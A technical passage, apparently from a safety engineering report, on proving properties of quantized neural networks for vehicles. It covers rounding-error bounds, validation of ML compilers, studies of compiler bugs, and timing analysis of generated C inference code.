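Some of the unproved tasks may be false, so the number proved may understate what the tool can do. If an interval of width 6.20 is centered on zero, the score can be off by up to 3.1 in either direction. If the rival's score has a similar error, a robustness proof needs an idealized margin above 6.2. The intervals widen with fewer bits. For the network with two layers of 100 neurons, the symbolic width is 2.14 at 8 bits, 3.11 at 6 and 7.11 at 4.

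When the interval is too wide to prove that the error stays below the limit, QEBVerif encodes both networks in one MILP problem and uses Gurobi to search for an input whose error reaches the limit. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the four smaller MNIST networks and on ACAS Xu, a common benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Propagation alone proved 60% of the tasks. With Gurobi and one hour per task, the tool solved 86%, and adding the hidden neurons' difference intervals as constraints raised this to 89%. Gurobi's rounding tolerances are a weakness here, as in direct integer verification.

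### Turning QEBVerif's result into a robustness proof

For classifiers, QEBVerif bounds only the score of the class that the idealized network predicts. That doesn't satisfy the fourth premise, so an engineer who wants to prove robustness has to add several things:

1. **A margin proof.** An ordinary verifier must show that the idealized margin over each rival is at least some $d$ on the same region.
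2. **A bound on the rivals.** The engineer can run the analysis for every score. It is usually better to bound the margin directly, by replacing the last layer with one output per rival. Its weights are the correct class's weights minus the rival's. In the quantized network, they must be differences of the stored weights, since rounding the differences again would describe another network.
3. **The final rounding.** QEBVerif leaves the output layer unrounded. If the chip requantizes its scores to 8 bits, each score can move by another half step, and the margin by a whole step. The engineer must also check that two high scores can't both reach the clamping limit and tie.
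4. **The real scales.** QEBVerif assumes zero points of 0 and scales that are powers of two. The difference formula works for any scales, but the tool would need changes.

### Zonotopes for the error

Debbas and colleagues use the zonotopes from the previous section, which enclose rounding and clamping together in one sloping strip. If a neuron's value $x$ lies between −2 and 2 before rounding and the upper clamping limit is far above 2, the strip is about $0.57x + 0.43 \pm 0.71$. Allowing ±0.5 for rounding first and then applying the standard strip for a ReLU would give ±0.875, and the extra width would accumulate over the layers.

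A *constrained* version adds inequalities, for instance that the output can't be negative. It gives tighter bounds but solves two linear programs for each output. Debbas and colleagues compared both versions with QEBVerif's symbolic mode on ten ACAS Xu networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The radius is in steps of 1/256.

| Radius | Plain zonotope, average width | Constrained zonotope, average width | QEBVerif symbolic, average width |
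|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175 | 112 | 74 |
| 19 | 512 | 327 | 194 |
| 26 | 1,108 | 706 | 435 |

On average, the plain version took 0.002 seconds, the constrained version 0.382 and QEBVerif 0.564, so the plain version was nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif. The advantage in tightness at small radii comes mostly from coarsely quantized networks. At radius 6, the constrained zonotope's width for 6-bit networks was 5.1, compared with 34.3 for QEBVerif, but QEBVerif was slightly tighter for 10-bit networks.

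All these tests used a single input point, and the results seem to depend heavily on the choice of network and point. At radius 6 and 8 bits, Debbas and colleagues measured an average width of 7.6 over all outputs for QEBVerif. Zhang and colleagues had reported 0.16 for the predicted class, averaged over five points on one network.

The method is also limited because it bounds the idealized and quantized networks separately, with no shared noise terms, and subtracts the output ranges at the end. The width of the error interval is therefore the sum of the widths of the two output ranges, and it would stay wide even if the networks were identical. This explains why the zonotope widths at radius 19 changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits. Sharing the input noise terms between the networks hardly changed the average width.

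For a robustness proof, the subtraction is worse than unnecessary. Let $L$ be the zonotope's lower bound on the deployed margin and $U$ its upper bound on the idealized margin. The method then shows that quantization lowers the margin by at most $U - L$. If another verifier has proved an idealized margin of at least $d$, the transfer argument gives

$$\text{deployed margin} \ \geq\ d - (U - L)$$

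Since $d$ can't be larger than $U$, this is never better than $L$, which the zonotope of the quantized network gives directly. The engineer should use $L$ and leave out the idealized model. The error interval is useful when the requirement itself limits the difference between the models, for example when the safety proof of a control loop holds for errors in the control signal up to a certain size.

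### Checking the lead at run time

A thin margin defeats the transfer argument, but a vehicle can detect one while it is driving. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, compute a threshold for each class $c$:

$$d_c = \max_x \Big( g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x) \Big) \quad \text{where } g \text{ chooses } c \text{ and } f \text{ does not}$$

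The threshold $d_c$ is the largest lead that class $c$ can have in the quantized network when the original network chooses another class. If the lead at run time is larger than $d_c$, the two networks must agree. The threshold holds for every input with values between 0 and 1, including inputs far from any test image.

Their tool, CoMPAQt, finds the threshold by solving a MILP that encodes both networks. Encoding the rounding exactly would take a binary variable for every bit of every neuron, so CoMPAQt allows any value within half a step of the unrounded one. It also bounds the difference between corresponding neurons, which reduces the search. If the solver runs out of time, CoMPAQt returns a threshold that may be higher than necessary but is still safe to use.

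At run time, the system starts with the 8-bit network. If the lead is too small, it moves to a more precise version, such as the 16-bit one, and runs the floating-point network only as a last resort. The system therefore always returns the original network's label. In the tests, its multiplications took on average 3.8 times less computation than those of the floating-point network alone. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen calculated this figure from the number of bits and did not measure time or energy on a chip. For an income classifier with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the threshold fell from 1.47 at 8 bits to 0.11 at 12 bits and 0.007 at 16 bits.

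Such a system preserves any proved property that concerns only the label, however small the idealized margin is. But it has several drawbacks for a vehicle:

- The networks in the tests were small, with two hidden layers or two convolutional layers and a dense one. A threshold over all inputs is harder to compute than a bound for a small region.
- The encoding leaves biases and sums unquantized, so it doesn't match an integer engine exactly. It also treats the floating-point network as exact, although the fallback program rounds.
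- The worst case is slower than having no quantization at all. By the same cost measure, running the 8-bit, 16-bit and floating-point networks in turn costs $8^2 + 16^2 + 24^2 = 896$, against 576 for the floating-point network alone. A vehicle with fixed deadlines has to reserve time for this, so the method saves energy but not peak computing capacity.

A second version avoids the computationally intensive fallback by using several 8-bit networks trained from different random seeds. It agreed with the original network on 99.994% of test inputs. When one of the other networks supplies the label, however, the guarantee applies to that network's floating-point version, which the original safety proof does not cover. A simpler option for a car is to keep one quantized network and treat a lead below the threshold as undecided, as in the comparison of redundant computers.

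### Choosing the number format from an error limit

Instead of quantizing first and bounding the error afterwards, an engineer can set the error limit and let a tool choose the number formats. Aster, by Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues (2023), in *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks*, does this for controllers with ReLU or linear layers:

1. Interval analysis finds the range of every operation and so the number of integer bits that prevents overflow.
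2. A MILP solver chooses the number of fractional bits for each layer's results. It minimizes the total number of bits while keeping the worst-case output error, relative to the idealized model, within the limit.
3. Aster then sets the precision inside each dot product. To add $p$ products, it carries $\lceil \log_2 p \rceil + 1$ extra fractional bits, which is 10 bits for a layer with 500 inputs.

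Partial sums can overflow without changing the result if the final total fits, because ordinary integer arithmetic wraps around. This part of the argument would fail on hardware that saturates instead.

One test network steers a simple model of a car from its position, speed and steering angle. For an error limit of 0.001, Aster took under 50 seconds and chose word lengths between 18 and 34 bits. On an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, the resulting program ran in 27 clock cycles, compared with 178 for code from an earlier sound tool. Aster also handled adaptive cruise control networks with three and five hidden layers, but it found no solution for versions with seven and ten, because its estimated ranges grew to around a billion.

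Lohar and colleagues chose the error limits in these tests themselves, since the networks came without any. In a vehicle project, these limits would have to come from the safety proof of the control loop. Aster uses the solver SCIP with a tolerance of $10^{-15}$ rather than Gurobi, whose tolerance is much larger than the rounding errors of a 32-bit format.

*Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar tool that applies the user's error limit to every output, as a margin proof requires. But the tool measures error against a 32-bit floating-point program, so the engineer must add a bound on the difference between that program and the idealized model.

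Both tools suit small controllers on hardware whose word lengths the engineer can choose. They don't help with an accelerator that accepts only 8-bit integers.

### Reusing a proof for the next version

A carmaker may quantize one network in several ways or retrain it regularly. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presents FANC, a tool that reuses parts of the original network's proof for the modified versions. FANC first looks for a *template* on the original network, which is a region of values at a middle layer from which the remaining layers always produce the right class. It then adjusts the template to fit the modified network. The verifier runs only the first layers of the modified network, and if their possible output values all lie inside the adjusted template, the property holds.

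This approach needs no error bound and produces a new proof for the modified network. FANC proves as many properties as the verifier it builds on, and its median speedup for quantized networks was 1.55x, with a maximum of 4.1x. However, Ugare and colleagues describe quantization as reducing the precision of the weights, and a proof that ignores activation rounding doesn't cover an integer engine. Activation rounding can add significant error. In QEBVerif's small example, the largest error is 0.044 when only the weights are quantized and 0.067 when the activations are quantized too.

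The savings are also unreliable. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that templates are very unlikely to save time in some cases. Their tool, FastCert, predicts these cases and skips the templates. It was 1.3 times faster on average than an earlier template method. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* considers a related problem in autonomous driving, where engineers fine-tune a network or extend the range of inputs that the proof must cover.

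### Choosing between the two routes

| Situation | Idealized proof plus error bound | Direct integer verification |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with few inputs | Works, but gives up some margin | Usually better, because the answer is exact |
| Thousands of hidden neurons | Can still prove some error limits, but the bounds are wide | Complete solvers mostly time out |
| 4 to 6 bits | The error often uses up the margin | Better, and solvers are faster with fewer bits |
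| 16 bits or more | Better, because the error is small | Slower, because each neuron has far more possible values |
| Thin margins | Fails, even for some true properties | Better |
| Frequent recompilation | The idealized proof remains valid, and only the error bound needs checking | A new proof for every change in the arithmetic |
| Unknown rounding rule | A larger allowance can cover all likely rules | Needs the exact rule |
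| Unknown weights or scales | Not possible | Not possible |

Direct verification makes the most sense for small networks. It doesn't need to reserve any margin for rounding error, and when a property is false, the solver finds an input that violates it, which the engineer can run on the chip. A failed transfer argument gives no such input and doesn't show whether the network violates the property or the error bound is too loose. Direct verification also requires only one proof, so two tools can't assume different regions or input scales.

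The error-bound approach requires less information about how the hardware rounds. An allowance of half an output step per neuron covers every rule that rounds once to the nearest integer. A whole step also covers rounding down and rounding twice, but it widens the bound. One proof can then cover two vehicle computers with different integer kernels, provided both stay within the allowance and use the same weights and scales.

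Separating the idealized proof from the error bound also helps when carmakers rebuild the inference engine often. If a new compiler version changes only how ties round, a bound with enough allowance still holds, and the engineer doesn't have to redo either part. If it changes the quantization scales, the engineer recomputes the error bound but keeps the idealized proof. Retraining changes the idealized model, so the engineer has to redo both.

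In most projects it makes sense to start with the fastest check. A plain zonotope analysis of the quantized network takes milliseconds on networks the size of ACAS Xu's and may be enough to prove the property. Where it fails, the engineer can try combining a proof about the idealized model with QEBVerif's difference bounds, then use the integer solver only on the regions that remain. For an 8-bit camera network with millions of weights, all of these methods will probably leave most regions unproved.

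Neither route works if the vendor's tool chooses the scales and doesn't disclose them, so the carmaker should ask for the scales before choosing the hardware.

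## Checking that the compiler preserved the verified model

Direct integer verification and the error-bound method both prove properties of a model. The inference compiler then translates that model into a program for the chip, and a mistake in this translation can make the program compute something else. For the proof to apply to the program, the engineer has to show that the compiler preserved the model, either exactly or within a stated tolerance.

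### The preservation argument

Call the verified model the source and the compiled program the target. Let $B_{\text{src}}(x)$ be the set of outputs that the source allows for input $x$, and $B_{\text{tgt}}(x)$ the set that the target can produce. The argument has two premises, each for every $x$ in the region $D$:

$$B_{\text{src}}(x) \subseteq S, \qquad B_{\text{tgt}}(x) \subseteq B_{\text{src}}(x)$$

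It follows that $B_{\text{tgt}}(x) \subseteq S$, so the compiled program also has the property. The verifier establishes the first premise. The second, called *refinement*, allows the compiler to choose among the outputs that the source permits, but not to add new ones.

The definition of refinement must count crashes and endless loops as outputs. Otherwise a program that never returns a result would have an empty set of outputs and would refine every source program. If the source can have undefined behaviour, such as reading beyond the end of an array, validation tools usually accept any target, so the proof about the source must rule it out. Refinement also doesn't cover timing, so a correct program can still miss a deadline.

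Quantization breaks the second premise. In the two-weight example, the idealized model allows only a margin of 0.0088 at the input (0.50, 0.52), but the deployed model returns −0.006, so it cannot be a refinement of the idealized model, however carefully the compiler is written. Engineers can avoid this problem by quantizing the model before compilation, verifying the integer model and using that as the compiler's source. The compiler can then reorder the integer sums without changing any bit of the result, provided that nothing overflows.

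Refinement also fails if the compiler reorders floating-point additions when the source fixes their order. The engineer can restore refinement by changing the source to allow any order, but the verifier then has to prove the property for every order, as Murray's certifier does.

Where exact refinement isn't available, a tolerance can replace it. The second premise becomes $|g(x) - f(x)| \leq \varepsilon$ for every $x$ in $D$, where $f$ is the source and $g$ the target, and the proved margin has to cover the difference, as in the transfer argument of the previous section. If the $i$-th compiler pass changes the final output by at most $\varepsilon_i$, then $n$ passes change it by at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_n$. Ten passes that each stay within 0.001 can together change the output by 0.01, which exceeds the margin of 0.0088. The engineer therefore needs one error budget for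 the entire compilation.

Tolerances for single layers are harder to combine, because later layers can magnify an early difference. Suppose layer $\ell$ of the source magnifies a difference in its input by at most a factor $K_\ell$, and the compiled layer differs from it by at most $\varepsilon_\ell$ on the same input. The accumulated difference $\delta_\ell$ then satisfies

$$\delta_\ell \leq K_\ell\,\delta_{\ell-1} + \varepsilon_\ell$$

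If three layers can each at most double a difference and the tolerance is 0.001 per layer, the limit on the accumulated difference grows from 0.001 to 0.003 to 0.007. Each $\varepsilon_\ell$ must also hold slightly outside the layer's original input range, because the earlier layers have shifted the values.

### Folding batch normalization into a convolution

The batch normalization fold from the opening section shows how a correct rewrite can still lose a property. For one output channel, a convolution computes $z = w \cdot x + b$, and the normalization layer then computes $y = s(z - \mu) + \beta$, where $s$, $\mu$ and $\beta$ are constants fixed after training. The compiler replaces both layers with a single convolution whose weights and bias are

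$$w' = s\,w, \qquad b' = s(b - \mu) + \beta$$

Substituting gives $w' \cdot x + b' = s(w \cdot x + b - \mu) + \beta = y$, so the two versions are equal for every real input.

Now take the weights 0.34 and −0.31, a factor $s$ of 0.77 and zeros for the other constants. The folded weights are 0.2618 and −0.2387. At the input (0.50, 0.52) the output is as follows:

| Arithmetic | Two separate layers | Folded layer |
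|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.006776 | 0.006776 |
| Every result rounded to three significant digits | 0.00693 | 0.00700 |
| Convolution weights rounded to multiples of 0.05 | 0.01463 | −0.005 |

In the last row, the fold changes the sign of the output. Separate quantization gives the weights 0.35 and −0.30, but the folded weights round to 0.25 and −0.25, so the output is negative whenever the second input is larger than the first. An outlier elsewhere in the layer can force such a coarse quantization step, as in the opening example. A tool that checks the fold in real arithmetic would correctly accept it, but the property would still fail on the chip. The safest sequence is to fold first, then quantize, then verify, because the fold is then no longer part of the compilation that needs checking.

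### Proving the compiler, or checking its output

Engineers can establish refinement in three ways. The first is to prove once that the compiler is correct for every program it accepts. This is the strongest result, but any change to an optimization requires a new proof. The second, *translation validation*, compares the source and target of each compilation without modifying the compiler. It works even if the compiler changes often, but the validator may time out or fail to recognize a correct result. The third is *credible compilation*, in which the compiler produces a certificate with the program, and a small checker uses the certificate to confirm refinement. Only the checker needs a correctness proof, but engineers have to extend the compiler to produce certificates.

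*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes Axon, a compiler from a small Fortran-like language to Arm assembly that combines two approaches. The basic translation is proved correct for all programs, while the optimizations produce a certificate for each program they transform. An AI coding agent wrote all of the code and proofs in 34 days, and the proof assistant Lean checks the proofs.

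For each instruction in the optimized program, a certificate records a matching instruction in the original, pairs of expressions that must be equal at that point, and the path through the original that corresponds to each step. The checker tests 31 conditions. If one fails, the compiler discards that optimization and continues. An early version of one optimization assumed that a variable keeps a single constant value throughout a loop, which is false when the loop assigns it several constants. The checker rejected the optimization for such loops and accepted it for the rest, so the compiled program lost some speed but remained correct.

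The checker has roughly 1,000 lines and its proof has over 4,500. The optimizations have about 1,350 lines and need no proof. Compiling 24 numerical benchmarks with optimizations took between 0.4 and 103 seconds each, while GNU Fortran took at most 0.14 seconds. The benchmark closest to a network layer, a matrix multiplication, compiled in 2.3 seconds but ran five times slower than GNU Fortran's optimized version.

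Axon's theorems rely on a model of the Arm processor that is about 500 lines long and has not itself been proved correct. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) ran random instruction sequences both in the model and on a real chip. Of 8,200 sequences, 82% exposed a defect, but there were only five separate defects, mostly in the unproved code that prints the assembly text. One of the five was in the model's comparison of floating-point numbers, which put negative numbers in reverse order. As a result, a network that picks the class with the highest score could have returned the wrong class even though the theorem was valid. After the repairs, another 4,600 sequences ran without a mismatch.

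Axon's processor model rounds a fused multiply-add twice, while the chip rounds it once, a known difference that the five repairs did not address. The same instruction broke bit-for-bit equality in one of the helicopter builds described earlier. Anyone using a verified compiler for a floating-point network should therefore read the processor model before the theorems.

### Validating tensor compilers

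Axon shows what is possible for a general-purpose language. Neural network compilers handle tensor operations, deep loop nests and special memory layouts, and each of the available tools for them covers only one stage.

MLIR is a compiler framework used by TensorFlow Lite and other tools. The validator mlir-tv, from 2022, encodes an MLIR function before and after a compiler pass as logical formulas, then uses an SMT solver to search for an input on which the second version fails to refine the first. Exact floating-point arithmetic is slow for solvers to reason about, so mlir-tv treats addition and multiplication as unknown functions with a few stated properties, such as $a + b = b + a$. If the two programs agree for all functions with those properties, they agree for the actual floating-point operations. This abstraction made mlir-tv 13.6 times faster on average than encoding the exact arithmetic.

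The mlir-tv team ran the tool on MLIR's unit tests, which contain 2,467 pairs of functions. It validated 433 pairs, timed out on 8 and failed on 8. The others presumably used features that it doesn't support. One error it exposed was a rule that simplified $x + 0$ to $x$, which is wrong when $x$ is negative zero. MLIR's developers have fixed it. The mlir-tv team also compiled three small networks and split each into functions of about ten instructions. The tool validated all seven passes for a text classifier. For the image classifiers SqueezeNet and MobileNet, it failed on the last two passes because of unsupported operations.

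mlir-tv can accept reordered sums by treating a sum as depending only on which terms it contains. This is reasonable for finding compiler bugs, but a validated pass may still change the rounded result. In an integer network, the assumption is true as long as the accumulator can't overflow.

Clément and Cohen (2022), in *End-to-End Translation Validation for the Halide Language*, validate a longer stretch of compilation. Halide is a language for image processing, including on cameras, in which the programmer defines each output by an equation and the compiler generates the loops. Their validator makes three checks:

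- The loops write every required output element.
- Every read is within bounds and finds a value that the program has already written.
- Each value written equals the one that the equation defines.

The last check is difficult for a running total because its value depends on all earlier iterations. The compiler therefore annotates each assignment with the value it should produce. For a matrix product, the annotation is that the total after step $k$ equals the sum of the first $k+1$ products. The validator then only has to prove that each step leads correctly to the next. The annotations need not be trusted, because a false one makes the proof fail. The method works for arrays of any size and scales to complete Halide benchmarks. Clément and Cohen identify two threats to its soundness: integer overflow, and Halide's "fast-math" simplifications, which treat floating-point numbers as real numbers.

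Liu, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Verified Tensor-Program Optimization Via High-level Scheduling Rewrites*, prove the rewrites correct in Coq (now Rocq). The programmer optimizes a tensor program by choosing a series of these rewrites, so the result needs no separate check. TensorRight uses an SMT solver to prove rewrite rules of Google's XLA compiler correct for tensors of any size, according to *Axon* (2026). That paper is about a tensor optimizer, not Rinard's compiler of the same name.

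Below the tensor level, many compilers that target CPUs use LLVM, a compiler infrastructure. Its validator Alive2 also uses an SMT solver, but it checks loops only up to a limited number of iterations and can time out on long instruction sequences. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) presents Trivet, in which a language model writes the refinement proof and Lean checks it. The proof can then cover loops and arbitrary bit widths. Berger, Briles and colleagues address the last step, translation to Arm machine code, in *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*. An engineer who deploys on an Arm CPU could in principle chain such tools from the tensor graph to the binary, provided that adjacent tools use the same semantics for the intermediate language they share.

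### From tensor code to accelerator commands

An accelerator carries out commands from the host processor rather than running ordinary machine code. The host writes settings into the accelerator's registers and then triggers one large operation, such as a whole linear layer. The compiler contains a *mapping* from a piece of tensor code to these commands. An error in the mapping, such as a wrong setting or a wrong assumption about what the hardware does, would corrupt every layer that uses it.

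Gaonkar, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators*, present Bolt, which they describe as the first framework to verify such mappings against a formal model of the hardware. The commands for a linear layer look simple, but in the hardware model they expand into 28 loops, nested up to seven deep. Bolt handles them in three steps:

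1. The user rewrites the tensor code until its loops match the loops in which the hardware computes. The linear layer took 29 rewrites.
2. The user states how the two sides store the same data, for instance which accumulator in which processing element holds a given output.
3. Bolt combines both sides into one program, and an SMT solver checks that the stated relations survive each loop iteration and that the outputs are equal at the end.

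The tests covered six mappings for two open-source accelerators, FlexASR for speech recognition and HLSCNN for convolutions, with a limit of six hours per proof:

| Mapping | Largest size verified | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Three pooling operations | Real hardware | 5 to 7 minutes each |
| Convolution that adds to earlier results | Real hardware | 5.7 hours |
| Linear layer | Scaled down | 5.1 hours (timed out at full size) |
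| Ordinary convolution | Smallest version only | 7 minutes (timed out at the next size) |

Each proof holds for one set of dimensions, so a layer of another size needs another run. The mapping for ordinary convolution, the operation a camera network needs most, has the weakest result. A proof on a scaled-down version could miss a bug that appears only at full size, although the small version keeps the same loops and data layout.

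Bolt also leaves the accelerator's number formats abstract. The user inserts the hardware's own multiplication and addition into the tensor code as unknown functions, and the proof shows that both sides apply them to the same data. It does not show that those functions round as the verified model assumes. *Automated Translation Validation of a Compiler* (Melchert, 2025) follows a whole compilation flow down to accelerator hardware, but according to Gaonkar and colleagues it relies on information from its own compiler and targets one restricted family of reconfigurable chips.

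| Tool | Step that it covers | What users must trust |
|---|---|---|
| mlir-tv | High-level tensor passes | Its reading of the MLIR documentation, and abstract floating-point arithmetic |
| Clément and Cohen | Halide equations to loops | Absence of overflow, and fast-math simplifications |
| Liu and colleagues | Rewrites between tensor programs | Everything below the tensor language |
| Rinard's Axon | Fortran-like code to Arm assembly | The processor model, the parser and the assembly printer |
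| Bolt | Tensor code to accelerator commands | The hardware model, the number formats and the user's rewrite rules |

The tensor tools are much better at proving that the right data reaches the right operation than at proving how the operation rounds. They therefore suit integer networks, because the written specification can define integer rounding exactly. A floating-point network still needs a separate bound on rounding error.

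### How often machine-learning compilers go wrong

Nobody seems to have published a miscompilation rate, the share of compiled networks that produce wrong results. The evidence consists of bug counts, which depend on how hard people look for bugs.

Su, Geng and colleagues (*TorchProbe*, 2023) tested the PyTorch compiler by fuzzing, or feeding it many generated programs. They rewrote each program in ways that shouldn't change its output and compared the compiled result with ordinary execution. They found 20 new bugs in the compiler and in Triton, the language it uses for GPU kernels. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them, though some were crashes, which a carmaker would notice during the build.

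In the largest study, *XLA from the Trenches*, Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) at Google tested the XLA compiler for TPUs, the company's data-center accelerators, with generated programs, operations from production workloads, and groups of AI agents that read the compiler's code. The work has led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, and another 103 findings are under review. Most of the fixed bugs were silent, meaning the program compiled and ran without an error but returned wrong numbers. That proportion is high partly because the team steered its agents away from crashes. The compiler already had nearly 200,000 test cases, which run more than a million times in total across the supported backends.

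| Part of the compiler | Share of defects |
|---|---|
| Low-level code generation for the main cores | 43% |
| Graph simplification and rewriting | 25% |
| Changes of precision and emulated number types | 14% |
| Code generation for the sparse-data cores | 10% |
| Custom kernels | 8% |

If a vehicle compiler had a similar distribution, validating only its graph rewrites would miss most of the defects.

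Some of the bugs depended on sizes that a small test doesn't reach. In one, the compiler stored array positions as 8-bit integers, so a write to position 5 of a 300-element array also overwrote position 261. In a separate bug, the program converted the constant 1.75 to an integer and back, which should give 1, but the compiler skipped the conversion and kept 1.75.

In a related case, a program measured rounding error by converting 32-bit values to float16 and back, then subtracting the result from the original. The compiler kept the values in 32-bit registers and skipped both conversions, so every difference was 0, whereas at least 93.7% were nonzero on the reference platform. The quantize and dequantize pairs in a QDQ file are conversions of the same kind. A compiler that drops such a pair produces a more precise network than the one the engineer verified.

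Cano and colleagues also describe failures in production. After a compiler update, one customer's evaluation metrics fell by a factor of 100. In another case, a search system silently lost about 30% of its top-ranked results.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to vehicles. XLA for TPUs changes constantly and compiles huge programs; in the study's sample, over 40% had more than 10,000 operations. A carmaker can freeze one compiler version and one network, and test that combination for months. But automotive compilers also fuse layers, split them into tiles and lower their precision, and many of the TPU bugs were in these steps. Automotive compilers also have fewer users to find errors, and outsiders can't inspect the code of closed-source ones. The TPU findings are good evidence that a mature compiler with an enormous test suite can still miscompile silently, but they can't be used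 to estimate how likely TensorRT or a vendor's NPU compiler is to do so. The safety argument has to address how much confidence the safety standard requires in such a tool.

### What can be checked from outside a closed engine

A vendor's engine usually comes without source code, certificates or a formal model of the chip, so none of the proof methods apply to it directly. The remaining option is to run the engine and compare its results with a reference implementation of the specification. This comparison will be the main evidence about the compiler unless the carmaker can deploy generated C code instead of the engine.

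In the layer-by-layer comparison described earlier, the engineer should give each reference layer the intermediate values that the engine produced, so that a difference in layer 3 doesn't reappear as a false alarm in layer 4. Google's method isolates each fused group of operations in this way and compares its output with that of an unfused version and a software reference. It also works backwards through each group to find valid inputs, such as positive values ahead of a square root, because invalid results cause false alarms or hide real errors. According to Cano and colleagues, 5% false alarms are enough to make compiler engineers ignore the tests.

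For an integer layer, the right tolerance is zero. If the specification leaves the vendor some freedom in requantization, a difference of one output step may be acceptable, but the error budget must then include it. For a floating-point layer, the engineer can use the worst-case or the measured thresholds of Yao and colleagues, who tested both by simulating an attacker who shifts every operator's output as far as its tolerance allows to change the final answer. Under worst-case bounds, the attack succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on an eight-billion-parameter language model. Under measured thresholds, it never succeeded, even when they made the thresholds three times wider. A compiler bug is unlikely to shift every layer in the most harmful direction, as this attacker tries to do. But the attack's success under worst-case bounds confirms that a network can pass every operator check and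 still give a different answer, as the formula for $\delta_\ell$ suggests.

Requesting intermediate values can change the compiled engine. When the Google team split the fused group in the float16 example, the values were written to memory in 16-bit format, which restored the missing rounding and removed the error. Google's tools can stop the chip and read its registers, but an outside customer usually can't do this. A carmaker can at least run the same inputs through the production engine and the version with extra outputs, and compare the final results bit for bit. If they differ, the layer comparison was made on a program that computes differently from the production engine.

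Google's tuning system tries many tile sizes for each operation to find the fastest, and it also compares their outputs. A carmaker can run a similar check, without access to the engine's internals, by building several engines from the same file with different optimization settings and comparing their outputs. If the network uses integer arithmetic with fixed scales and rounding, the outputs should match exactly, and any difference means that at least one engine is wrong. Matching outputs are weaker evidence that the engines are correct, because a bug in a shared compiler pass would affect every build.

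All of this is testing, and it covers only the inputs that someone tried. Even for a layer meant to compute $Wx + b$ from $n$ inputs, a few thousand runs don't prove the compiled kernel correct. Outputs at $n + 1$ well-chosen points fully determine the layer only if the kernel really computes a function of that form. A kernel that saturates or overwrites a neighbouring value does not, and without the code, the engineer can't rule that out for the inputs between the test points.

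A run-time check would be stronger for each input. If a second processor recomputes every layer and confirms that the engine stayed within a proved tolerance, the margin argument holds for the current image, whatever the compiler did. But the second processor needs about as much computing power as the first, and it has to finish before the vehicle acts on the result.

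## Generating inference code that can be analysed and proved

For a small network, a carmaker may not need a vendor's inference engine. A code generator can turn the trained network into plain C, which the carmaker's usual compiler builds for an ordinary processor core. Engineers can read that C, trace each line back to the model, calculate its longest possible running time and prove facts about it with general software tools. The main drawback is that the code runs too slowly for most camera networks.

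### One layer in C

This is a dense 8-bit layer with 10 inputs and 32 outputs, slightly simplified:

```
1   static const int8_t  W[32][10] = { ... };
2   static const int32_t B[32]     = { ... };
3   static int8_t out[32];
4   for (int i = 0; i < 32; i++) {
5       int32_t acc = B[i];
6       for (int j = 0; j < 10; j++)
7           acc += W[i][j] * (in[j] - ZX);
8       int32_t v = rescale(acc, M0[i], S[i]);
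9       out[i] = clamp(ZY + v, LO, HI);
10  }
```

Each line corresponds to something in the model or its arithmetic specification:

| Line | Source |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Stored weights and biases |
| 3, 4 | Number of output neurons |
| 5 | Bias, in accumulator units |
| 6, 7 | Matrix product, input zero point and order of additions |
| 8 | The channel's multiplier and shift, and the rounding rule |
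| 9 | Output zero point and clamping limits, including a fused ReLU |

The loop limits are constants, the compiler fixes all memory addresses, and the program never calls an operating system. Apart from rounding and clamping, it does the same work for every input. The order of additions is also visible in the code (the bias, then the products from 0 to 9), whereas vendors often don't disclose it.

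### Bounding the execution time

A correct steering command is useless if it arrives too late. The *worst-case execution time* (WCET) is the longest time a program can take on a given processor, over all inputs. Measurements can miss the slowest case, so safety engineers prefer to calculate an upper bound on the WCET from the machine code.

A timing analyzer divides the machine code into blocks without branches. For each block $b$ it uses a model of the processor's pipeline and caches to find a maximum number of cycles, $c_b$. If $n_b$ is the number of times block $b$ runs, then

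$$\text{WCET} \leq \max \sum_b c_b\, n_b$$

where the maximum covers every combination of counts that the branches and loop limits allow. Suppose line 7 takes at most 12 cycles and the rest of the outer loop at most 40. The layer then takes at most $32 \times (10 \times 12 + 40) = 5{,}120$ cycles, or 17 microseconds at 300 MHz.

Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, explain that this calculation is difficult when interpreters, operating systems or code written to run many different networks make the possible paths hard to list, or when an unsuitable processor makes them hard to time. Their generator writes C code specific to a single network. They used it for a model race car that needs a steering command every 100 milliseconds. On Patmos, a research processor designed for timing analysis, the bound on execution time was 83 milliseconds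 in fixed-point arithmetic and 3,235 milliseconds in floating point, so only the fixed-point version was sure to meet the deadline.

On a Raspberry Pi, the generated code took 0.98 milliseconds on average to run the same network, ten times as long as TensorFlow Lite. But over a million runs, the slowest took 1.4 milliseconds with the generated code and 2.3 with TensorFlow Lite. A system with a fixed deadline has to allow for the slowest run, so it may need to reserve less time for the generated code.

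A valid bound can still be far above the actual execution time. In *Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device*, Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues analyzed an 8-bit audio network with about three million parameters, also on Patmos. The bound was 64.4 million cycles, while the measured time was 28.6 million. More than half of the bound came from the data cache, because the analyzer couldn't determine which addresses the program would read and so assumed that every read would miss the cache.

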